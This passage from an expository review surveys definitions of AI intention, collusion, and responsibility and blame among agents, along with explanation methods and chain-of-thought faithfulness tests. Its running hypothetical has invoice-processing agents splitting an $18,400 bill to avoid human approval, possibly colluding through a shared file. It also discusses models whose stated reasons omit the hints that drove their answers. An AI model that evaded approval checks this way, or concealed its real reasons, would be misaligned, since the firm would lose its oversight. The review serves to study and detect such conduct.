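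Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. By their definition, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, but by Ashton's he obliquely intended it if he was almost certain that the fire would reach it. Suppose the reader made two entries because the invoice had two items, but was practically certain, based on its model of the firm's procedures, that nobody would then review the payment. Under Ashton's definition, it obliquely intended to avoid the review. Oblique intent is also easier to prove, because the investigator needs to show what the agent foresaw but not exactly what it was aiming at.

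Taken literally, Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. When an agent has no explicit aim, Ashton infers one if the agent foresaw the result and could have chosen an action less likely to cause it. Bob's destruction of the car would then be directly intended too, since he could have left the garage alone. Almost any avoidable side effect would count as directly intended, so the definition would no longer distinguish direct from oblique intent.

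### Inferring intention from behaviour

All this requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed and it can choose again. If it does, and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have produced the change, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

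The behavioural and subjective versions provably agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a policy with the highest expected utility under every change to its environment. It must also stick with its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. If an optimal agent switches once the outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one, which is the subjective condition. Conversely, if the guarantee makes the alternative just as good, the agent must switch because of the second condition.

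Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained by trial and error has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, the agent's reason for going to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. A full test would have to try every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible.

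They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

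The test can give a misleading result, as one of Ward and colleagues' examples shows. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", the model refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

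A language model agent has to be told that the outcome is guaranteed, usually through added text, and that text may affect its behaviour for other reasons. If the firm reruns the reader with the note "this invoice needs no approval", the word "approval" may make the reader more careful. A better design would also run the reader with a control note that mentions approval without waiving it, and compare the results.

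### Imperfect agents and single runs

The equivalence proof does not cover agents that are not robustly optimal, and for them the behavioural test can err in both directions. A reader that learned to split invoices because splitting once sped up payment may keep doing so after the firm abolishes the approval rule. The test would then find no intention, although the habit arose because splitting avoided approval. A reader that reacts to irrelevant wording may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to approval, and the test would wrongly find an intention.

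The reader may also behave differently from run to run by chance. If it splits such invoices six times in ten, one rerun without a split means little. The investigator has to compare how often it splits them with the approval rule in force and how often without it. Ward and colleagues report single conversations with GPT-4 and no such frequencies, so their examples are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring the model's behavior.

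Suppose the vendor has withdrawn the model and only the log of a finished run remains. The behavioural definition compares what the agent did with what it would have done under a guarantee. The log records only what the agent did, so even a complete log cannot show whether the definition is met.

Older logs may help, though. A $6,000 invoice needs no approval however the reader enters it, so invoices of that size can be used to check how the reader behaves when avoiding approval is already guaranteed. If it split small two-item invoices as often as large ones, the $18,400 case can be explained without an intention to avoid approval. If it split only those above $10,000, there is more reason to suspect that intention, although large invoices may differ in other ways, such as coming from suppliers who bill by item. Intention-aware policy graphs, an explanation method, similarly estimate an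 agent's intentions from many recorded steps.

### Whether software can intend anything

Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against describing language models with words like "believes", "knows" and "intends". Doubts about the concept of intention are older than language models. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and that the field still has no agreed definition.

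Ward and colleagues reply that a behavioural definition describes how a system's conduct would change if an outcome were certain, and makes no claim about minds. Anyone with access to the system can test for that change. Ashton adds that courts already convict companies of crimes that require intent, but notes the obvious objection that companies consist of humans with their own intentions. Ashton also points out that crows and octopuses behave in ways people readily describe as intentional.

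The behavioural reply succeeds, but it also attributes intention to very simple systems. A thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm, so it behaviourally intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems and consider it more appropriate for those that more closely resemble a rational agent. An investigator can avoid the dispute by reporting only the finding that the reader splits two-item invoices when they would otherwise need approval, and not when they wouldn't. The truth of that finding doesn't depend on any view about minds. The firm or a court can then decide whether it satisfies a rule that says "in order to".

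### Agreement, convention and convergence

Philosophers have mostly studied shared intention in people. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each intends this to happen through both their intentions and compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Margaret Gilbert requires more. She argues that two people who go for a walk together have made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone and which entitles each to object if the other wanders off. An explicit agreement is the clearest way to create such a commitment, and Ashton likewise describes criminal conspiracy as an agreement between two or more parties to commit an offence.

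A convention needs no agreement. David Lewis defined it, roughly, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if the others do. Driving on the right is an example. In independent convergence, the parties behave in matching ways for reasons that do not depend on each other, like commuters who all open their umbrellas when it rains.

Suppose the reader and the payer each score 1 point when a bill gets paid without waiting for approval, but the reader loses 0.1 points for making a second entry and the payer loses 0.1 for making a second transfer. If the reader makes two entries and the payer pays them separately, each scores 0.9. If the payer combines entries for the same supplier, the total goes over the limit, and the reader loses 0.1 points with no benefit. So splitting the bill is worthwhile for the reader only if the payer pays the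 entries separately. At least three histories could lead to the same two entries and two transfers.

- Agreement: weeks earlier, the reader proposed the arrangement in a shared file and the payer accepted. Neither has mentioned it since.
- Convention: nobody proposed anything. Each agent's memory of past runs showed that bills went through faster this way, and each continues because it expects the other to continue.
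- Independent convergence: the agents score points for other things. The reader scores for reproducing the invoice item by item, and the payer's banking tool takes one entry at a time. Each would do the same whatever the other did.

The log of the invoice run is identical in all three cases. Rerunning the agents can distinguish some of them. If the payer starts combining entries in a rerun and the reader then stops splitting, the reader's conduct depended on the payer's, which rules out convergence of this kind. But the reader would make the same change under either an agreement or a convention. To tell those two apart, the investigator needs the earlier exchange, and failing to find one proves little unless the record of the agents' communications is complete.

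The definition of Ward and colleagues doesn't separate these cases either. With the payer's behaviour treated as a fixed part of the reader's world, a single entry would give the reader 1 if the firm waived approval, more than the 0.9 it gets from splitting, so the reader intended to avoid approval. The same holds for the payer, whether the two agreed or merely settled into a pattern. It can also hold for agents that converged independently, if each had discovered for itself that small sums move faster and took no account of the other. Agents can therefore each intend the same result without sharing an intention. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) makes a related distinction between coordinated intention, where a single agent plans around what it knows of the others' intentions, and cooperative intention, which requires the active cooperation of everyone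 involved.

### Several agents deciding at once

Treating the payer as a fixed part of the world was a simplification. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy, and leave cases with several decision-makers to future work. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), which develops a logic that distinguishes intended results from side effects, also leaves such cases to future work.

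The guarantee causes a problem because the payer may respond to it. If the firm waives approval and the reader makes one entry, the reader's expected utility depends on whether the payer goes on as before or changes its own policy. When the agents could settle into several stable patterns, the payer's response may not be uniquely determined, in which case one of the two numbers the definition compares is not well defined.

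A second problem arises when either agent could have produced the result alone. Suppose two agents share the aim of hiding a mistake, and each deletes the same file, knowing that the other will delete it too. Neither loses anything by doing so, and neither affects whether the file survives, because the other would delete it anyway. The results of Ward and colleagues imply that an agent cannot intentionally cause something that would be the same under all its policies. Applied to each agent separately, their definition therefore implies that neither intended the deletion, although together they plainly did.

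One solution is to treat the group as the agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) do so when a model with a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts how the group behaves, including how it responds to changes. Their basic example is a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to predict the true reward. Neither part maximises the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that does.

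They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the prediction error by 95 percent under a system that charges voters for their effect on others and by 89 percent when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error grew by 9 percent. So how the citizens' votes are combined affects whether it is useful to say "the country wants less pollution".

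This suggests an experiment for the invoice example, in which the firm forces the reader to make one entry per invoice and watches how the other agents respond. If the payer then began to pay large bills in instalments, the three agents would be behaving like one agent that works around the approval. That description would be much less convincing if nothing else changed. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that members whose policies never respond to anything cannot form a group agent in any interesting sense.

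But the members of a group agent, in their sense, need not have agreed on anything. They mention that people may view markets and schools of fish as group agents. They also point out that behaviour alone does not determine goals, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent indifferent to every outcome. The approach can support the claim that the agents worked as a unit, but not that they conspired. Regret tests of pricing algorithms likewise examine conduct, not whether there was an agreement.

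### Responsibility without intention

An agent can be responsible for something it did not intend. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, leave intention out on purpose and measure how close each participant came to deciding the outcome. If an act is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

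Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. One voter switching sides would not change the outcome, but if five others had also switched, the result without that voter's switch would have been 6 to 5, and that voter would have been decisive. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5 instead, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, because they do not divide a fixed amount among the voters.

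In the invoice case, the checker would presumably have prevented the loss if it had compared the bank accounts, so its degree of responsibility for the loss is 1. If the firm had instead run eleven copies of the checker and paid on a majority vote, and all eleven had passed the invoice, each copy's degree would be 1/6. Spreading a bad decision over more agents lowers each agent's degree, whether the agents conspired or just shared a flaw.

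The result also depends on which changes the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter has a single vote and another controls 1,000. If the model allows the large voter to split those votes equally, the small voter would have been decisive after the split, and so has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Few people would consider the small voter half as responsible as the large one.

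Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knows. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Blame for failing to coordinate

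Blame based on what each agent could do alone gives odd results in groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly believes that at least ten others will overfish and that his own restraint would not help, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each therefore has almost no individual blame for an outcome that the group could easily have avoided.

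Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They consider the ways its members could have coordinated and calculate for each

δ · (N − extra cost) / N

where δ is the amount by which coordination would have reduced the probability of the bad outcome, and N determines how heavily cost counts. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value among these options. If the fishermen have no common language, coordination costs too much and the value is close to 0. If they could cheaply have agreed on fines, it is high.

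Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value from game theory to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members. It averages how much each member adds to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup. They show that this is the only division that assigns all the blame, doesn't depend on the members' names, and gives a member more blame when that member's contributions are larger.

Their worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everybody thinks should pass. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, and that this would rise to 95 percent if all seven applied social pressure. The pressure would have raised the bill's chance of passing by about 45 percentage points. After the deduction for cost, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390, and this member's share is 0.073.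 If changing her vote had cost her a quarter as much, her share would have been 0.120. A member with the original beliefs and costs who voted yes would still have a share of 0.022, because she too could have put pressure on the others.

The cost of coordination is an awkward input for AI agents because the firm sets it. Three agents with a shared file can compare notes easily, so as a group they are more blameworthy for missing a fraud than if the firm had kept them apart. Yet keeping them apart is a sensible precaution against collusion. Someone also has to choose which beliefs, expressed as probabilities, to use in assessing blame. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, avoid probabilities and blame a group only if the outcome occurred and the group knew how to prevent it. This is stricter than requiring only that the group had a way to prevent it, since a group may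 have had one without knowing.

### Responsibility when agents act in turn

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent one action, while the invoice agents acted one after another and reacted to what came before. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how this causes problems for the usual definitions of cause. In its example, a bodyguard can put an antidote into a man's water or his wine, and an assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the man dies.

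Suppose an assassin poisons a man's wine, but would have poisoned his water if a bodyguard had put an antidote in the wine, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. A leading definition, by Halpern and Pearl, still makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death. It holds the assassin's action fixed, and an antidote in the wine would then have saved the man. Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the death. Changing the assassin's action is enough, so that set excludes the bodyguard's choice.

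Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider whether an agent would have faced the same situation if earlier actions had been different. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass at noon and would have poisoned it at one o'clock if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing the noon action and preventing the later one. The researchers count only the noon poisoning as a cause and treat the later action as a background condition, because the assassin would have seen a clean glass at one o'clock instead of a poisoned one.

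Chockler and Halpern's measure counts the necessary changes. Here there are two, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Having a second attempt in reserve thus lowers the assassin's responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own background actions out of the count, which brings the degree back to 1. The equivalent in the invoice example would be a payer that was ready to pay by another route if the bank refused the transfer.

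In simulations of Goofspiel, a card game, the corrections to the definition of cause changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility, so the choice of definition can matter as much as the facts. Finding all the causes is also laborious. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to do it more efficiently.

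These calculations assume that the investigator knows how every agent would have acted if events had gone differently, including the results of any random draws. Triantafyllou and colleagues stress that several causal models can fit the same agents equally well and still imply different outcomes for those altered events. If the reader had made a single entry for $18,400, the checker might or might not have looked up the bank account. The log doesn't show which, because it records only the checker's response to two entries of $9,200.

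## Methods that explain agents' behaviour, and tests of them with people

Investigators can partly fill in what a log leaves out by watching the agent in many other situations, or in a simulator. Most explanation methods do this and then describe the pattern of behaviour in a chart or a sentence. Feature attribution, the most familiar method, instead varies the input to a single decision.

### Ranking the inputs

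LIME and SHAP are the best-known forms of feature attribution. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, such as a job advertisement with some words removed, and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, and the weights show which words raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP uses the Shapley value to divide the prediction among the words, the same formula that Friedenberg and Halpern used to divide blame among the members of a group. Both methods produce a ranked list of features.

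Chaduvula and colleagues measured how stable such rankings are for two classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the inputs slightly and compared the rankings before and after using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The average correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word counts and 0.61 for a small neural network. Neither classifier is an agent, and a stable ranking can still be unfaithful, because a method can return the same wrong ranking every time.

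They then studied 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. To apply SHAP, they reduced each run to six yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent had kept track of the state of the task. They trained a small model to predict success from these features and used SHAP to rank them by their influence on the model's predictions. The most influential feature was whether the agent's actions fitted the customer's goal, followed by consistent state tracking and valid tool calls.

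This ranking summarises 50 runs, but the airline can't use it to find out what went wrong in any one run. The ranking also describes the small model rather than the agent, so the experiment does not test attribution on the agent's individual steps. Chaduvula and colleagues think attribution can be informative for those steps, given enough context.

### Scoring the record against a rubric

The six features came from a rubric, a list of written criteria. Another language model, GPT-5, used the record of each run to judge whether the agent had broken each criterion. It received the actions, tool calls and observations, but not the task's outcome. The output for each run is a list of broken criteria, which an investigator can check against the record. In the invoice case, such a judge could flag the missing comparison of bank accounts if a criterion required that comparison.

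GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 53 percent of the failed airline runs and 19 percent of the successful ones. An agent with this flaw might keep using a travel date that the customer has since changed. Of the runs with the flaw, 37.5 percent succeeded, compared with 73.5 percent of those without it.

These percentages imply 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but elsewhere Chaduvula and colleagues report 22 failures and 28 successes. Only 16 runs had the flaw, so reclassifying three runs could change the ratio noticeably. The pattern also did not appear in a second test, where an agent completed only two of 33 web research tasks.

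A broken criterion is not necessarily the cause of a failure, either. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones (45 against 32 percent), presumably because the agent could recover from them. The rubric improved on SHAP by naming a candidate fault in each run. Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare GPT-5's judgements with faults known in advance, so they can't say how often the rubric named the right one.

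### Summaries and answers for teams of agents

Another group of methods is for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). These agents are often simulated robots, and they produce no readable chain of thought. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) starts with centralised teams, in which a single policy chooses all the agents' actions based on everything they observe.

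Their method needs a sample of the team's behaviour and a list of yes-or-no features, such as "has detected the victim". It describes every situation by these features and counts how often one situation leads to another. The result is a graph with a probability on every arrow. For three rescue robots, the graph had 63 situations and 577 arrows, too many to read. The method therefore looks for the most probable path from the start to the completed mission. It gives each arrow the length −log p, where p is its probability, so the shortest path has the largest product of probabilities. The output is a chart with three columns: a drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire.

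The method can use the same graph to answer questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" It separates the situations in which the drone rescues the victim from all the others. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest combination of features that is true of the first group and false of the second, and a template turns that combination into a sentence.

Without further guidance, this method gives odd answers. One was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot does not detect the fire. That condition separated the two groups in the sample, but the fire has nothing to do with the rescue. The answer also omitted that a rescue takes both a drone and a ground robot. Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter that keeps only the robots and features that a domain expert considers relevant to the task. On the larger problems, the unfiltered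 method had not produced an answer after an hour, while the filtered one took less than four seconds, even with 19 robots. But part of the explanation now comes from the person who set up the filter rather than from the robots' behaviour.

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023), users can ask about the order of events, for example why two robots don't remove the obstacle before one of them fights the fire alone. The method translates the order that the user expected into a logical formula:

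P>0 [ ◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇τ₂) ]

Here τ₁ is the removal of the obstacle by those two robots, τ₂ is the firefighting by one robot, and ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true if, with a probability above zero, τ₁ happens at some point and τ₂ at that point or later. A program searches the graph for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds none, it runs the policy again from the situations that came closest to the user's order, in case the sample was too small. If there is still no path, it looks for the first task that fails and compares the situation with those in which robots completed that task. The explanation might be that fighting the fire takes two robots. The program then corrects that part of the user's order and continues until it has explained every failure.

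The behaviour of decentralised teams is harder to explain, because each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Boggess (2025) warns in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that combining the agents' separate histories can describe the team's behaviour incompletely, or even show behaviour that never occurs. Without a common clock, it may also be impossible to tell which of two agents acted first.

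Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, solve this with a diagram that shows only the order that the histories establish. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then helps robot 2 with a rescue, while robot 2 fights a fire before the rescue. The diagram has arrows from the rubble to the rescue and from the fire to the rescue, but none between the rubble and the fire. Answers to questions use "must" when a task is known to come first, and "may" when the order is unknown. The method worked for agents that shared their experience during training and for agents that trained independently.

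"Must" describes only the sampled runs. If robot 2 happened to fight the fire first in every sampled run, the answer could list the fire as a condition even though the rescue didn't depend on it. A list of "may" conditions can also be too long to be useful. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, one answer contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

For nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram has about 8 nodes, while a set of separate graphs, one per robot, has 534. But each diagram covers only one run, while the separate graphs covered 100. Each of those runs produced a different diagram, so in this case there was no most frequent diagram to show as typical.

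### Explaining an action by the goal it makes likely

People usually explain an action by its purpose. Such explanations are easiest to give for agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns the logs of such agents into a plain-language narrative. When a user asks about an event, the tool selects the earlier events that led to it. For example, a car may have turned left because it had formed a new belief about traffic on the main road. If an agent has a learned policy, somebody has to infer its goals from its behaviour.

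Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, do this with a graph much like the one for the rescue robots. Each node is a situation s, described by simple features. Each arrow carries the probability P(s′, a | s) that the agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′. The researchers then propose a desire d, which consists of a set of situations S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire there. For a cooking agent, S_d could be all situations in which it stands at the counter with soup, and a_d the act of serving it. The strength of the agent's intention in situation s is

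I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last situation of p)

The sum covers every path p that leads from s to a situation in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way, and P(p) is the probability of that path. I_d(s) is therefore the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil the desire. If this probability reaches a threshold C chosen by the user, the researchers ascribe the intention to the agent.

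Suppose the invoice firm builds such a graph for its three agents as one system, and proposes the desire "pay a large bill without approval". In past runs, the reader split large two-item bills 60 percent of the time, the checker passed 90 percent of split bills, and the payer always paid the ones that passed. A bill with a single entry always went to a person. When a large two-item bill arrives, the value is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the firm would ascribe the intention to the agents. If someone asked why the agents made two entries, the firm could use the method to explain that this furthers the desire, because it raises the value from 0.54 to 0.9.

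The firm would get the same numbers if the reader was just copying the invoice item by item. The calculation shows that splitting the bill makes unapproved payment likely, but not whether the agents split it for that reason or unapproved payment was only a side effect. Ward and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two by whether the agents would still split the bill if approval were waived.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, they could ascribe an intention to a trained agent 77 percent of the time, and the agent fulfilled those intentions with a probability of 91 percent. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an ascribed intention only about 15 percent of the time. Periods with no ascribed intention can also be informative. For example,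 one agent showed no intention for about 80 steps while it was waiting for a plate that its partner never passed.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the probability that an agent fulfils its ascribed intentions "reliability", but an agent with no aims, which picked its actions at random, also scored high on it. It had reached the rare situations, less than 0.1 percent of the total, in which even random actions soon completed a task.

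The result also depends on which desires the researchers propose. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph built from 830 recorded city drives of about 20 seconds each. The proposed desires include safe ones, such as stopping for pedestrians at a crossing, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring pedestrians. A car fulfils the desire to ignore pedestrians if it is moving at medium or high speed with pedestrians ahead and doesn't brake, so a car that failed to notice them would appear to intend to ignore them. The data didn't include the colour of traffic lights, and the researchers assumed that every light was red.

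Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, acknowledges that the value depends on both how much an agent pursues a goal and how easy the goal is to reach. Montese proposes comparing it with the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to reach that goal. In the invoice example this maximum is 1, because the agents could always split, pass and pay. Their actual value of 0.54 would suggest that they did not do all they could to avoid approval. Montese also doubts whether explanations by purpose are reliable for agents built on language models, since these models learn to predict text.

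### Questioning a simulator

All these graphs describe what agents usually do. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that tests whether one agent's action depended on another's by changing the situation and running it again. AXIS gives a language model access to a traffic simulator and four commands. "Add" puts another vehicle on the road, "remove" takes one away, "whatif" makes a vehicle do something else from a given moment, and "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing.

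In one scenario, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model receives a text description of the road and the vehicles' movements, and might begin with the command remove(1). The simulator restarts the scene without vehicle 1 and lets the others drive by their own policies. This time vehicle 0 stays in its lane. The simulator returns the new movements as text, along with scores for vehicle 0's journey, such as travel time. The language model writes a provisional explanation and chooses its next command. It might use "whatif" to keep vehicle 0 in its lane with vehicle 1 present, in which case vehicle 0 has to slow down. After at most ten rounds, the language model gives its final answer that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 was merging in front of it and would have forced it to brake.

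Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, and compared its explanations with those the same models wrote without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, and no people took part. It rated how satisfying each explanation was and how well it matched one written by the researchers, both from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to pick a vehicle's goal and next action from four options each.

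With AXIS, the correctness ratings rose for all five models, from a range of 2.6–3.7 to 3.2–4.2. But the researchers counted only the best round of each AXIS conversation, chosen by its satisfaction and correctness ratings, while the models without the simulator had a single attempt. Some of the gain may therefore come from this selection.

The prediction scores were not used to make that choice, and they are less uniform. Accuracy on goals rose for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Accuracy on the next action rose for two, from 59 to 73 percent and from 27 to 64 percent, and fell for three. Claude 3.5 scored 53 percent with no explanation, and scored lower when given the explanations that two of the models produced using AXIS. With roughly 22 questions per model, the smaller differences amount to one or two answers.

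### What people learned from the explanations

For their 2022 study of robot teams, Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 participants through university mailing lists, most of them under 25. Everyone used both the new method and a simpler alternative, and answered multiple-choice questions about the robots, such as which ones had to work together to remove an obstacle. Participants averaged 1.8 out of 2 correct answers with the summary charts, compared with 0.9 when they watched an animation of the same events. With the filtered answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions, they averaged 5.2 out of 6, compared with 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. The significance tests appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave several, so they overstate the certainty. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

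The 2026 study of decentralised teams was much smaller. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate graphs for each robot. Another 21 people predicted what robots would do. They did better with the "must" and "may" answers than with answers that left out the uncertain conditions, by two to three standard deviations for each type of question.

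Participants also rated the explanations for qualities such as completeness, satisfaction and trustworthiness. These ratings often did not match performance. In 2022, the charts doubled the number of correct answers, but participants rated them significantly higher than the animations only for completeness. The summaries in the 2026 study had the same result, and Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the alternative's familiar flowchart layout. Explanations that answered questions improved both ratings and performance in both studies.

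Claude 3.5's ratings of AXIS diverged even more. With DeepSeek-V3, satisfaction rose from 2.7 to 3.5 while accuracy in predicting the next action fell from 59 to 45 percent. With GPT-4.1, satisfaction fell and accuracy rose. Gyevnár and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 often gave explanations lower ratings for omitting exact times and distances, which human readers might not want.

Satisfaction measures an explanation's plausibility, so it can't show that the explanation is faithful. Correct prediction is better evidence that people have learned something true about the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show why the agents behave that way. Suppose every two-item invoice the firm has received was for more than $10,000. A manager would predict the reader's behaviour perfectly whether they believed that it splits all two-item invoices or only those that would otherwise need approval. No user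 study based on those invoices could show which explanation was faithful.

As with the question of intention, a two-item invoice for $6,000 would distinguish between the two. AXIS runs this kind of experiment when it removes a vehicle to see whether another still changes lanes. These experiments require a simulator and every agent's policy, and the language model that writes up the results may still misstate them.

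## Do an agent's stated reasons match what drove its action?

Unlike a simulated robot, an agent built on a language model writes about its own decisions. Suppose the checker's chain of thought reads "The supplier exists and the order is for $18,400, so both entries match." Three weeks later the firm asks why it passed the entries, and the checker gives the same two reasons. This agreement confirms less than it seems to, because only the chain of thought came early enough to influence the action, and the model may have written its later answer by rereading that text in the record.

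To find out whether either text names the real reason, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds.

### Planting a hint

Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". When the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches where the hint is acknowledged. The invoice firm could run the same test by giving the checker the reader's message with and without the word "verified".

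Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Two years later, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In those cases, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint stated the user's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9 percent of the time.

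The rates depend heavily on who or what judges the stated reasons. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. This may be partly because a model can mention a hint ("the user thinks it's B") without admitting that the hint mattered.

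Chance can mislead here, as it can in tests of intention. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between identical runs. If the checker switches its answer once after seeing the word "verified", the switch may be a coincidence, in which case its chain of thought would be right not to mention the word.

### Cutting the reasoning short

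Hint tests show whether the text omits a cause that the experimenters planted, but not whether the reasons the model did write had any influence. Researchers test for that influence by altering the text.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. Each time they forced the model to answer at once and recorded pᵢ, its confidence in that answer after i sentences. The gain from a sentence is

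Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, this gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer at one point rather than gradually. Across four sets of problems, gpt-oss-20b reached the boundary after 43 to 68 percent of its reasoning. Another model, gemma-4-26B, reached it after 13 to 23 percent.

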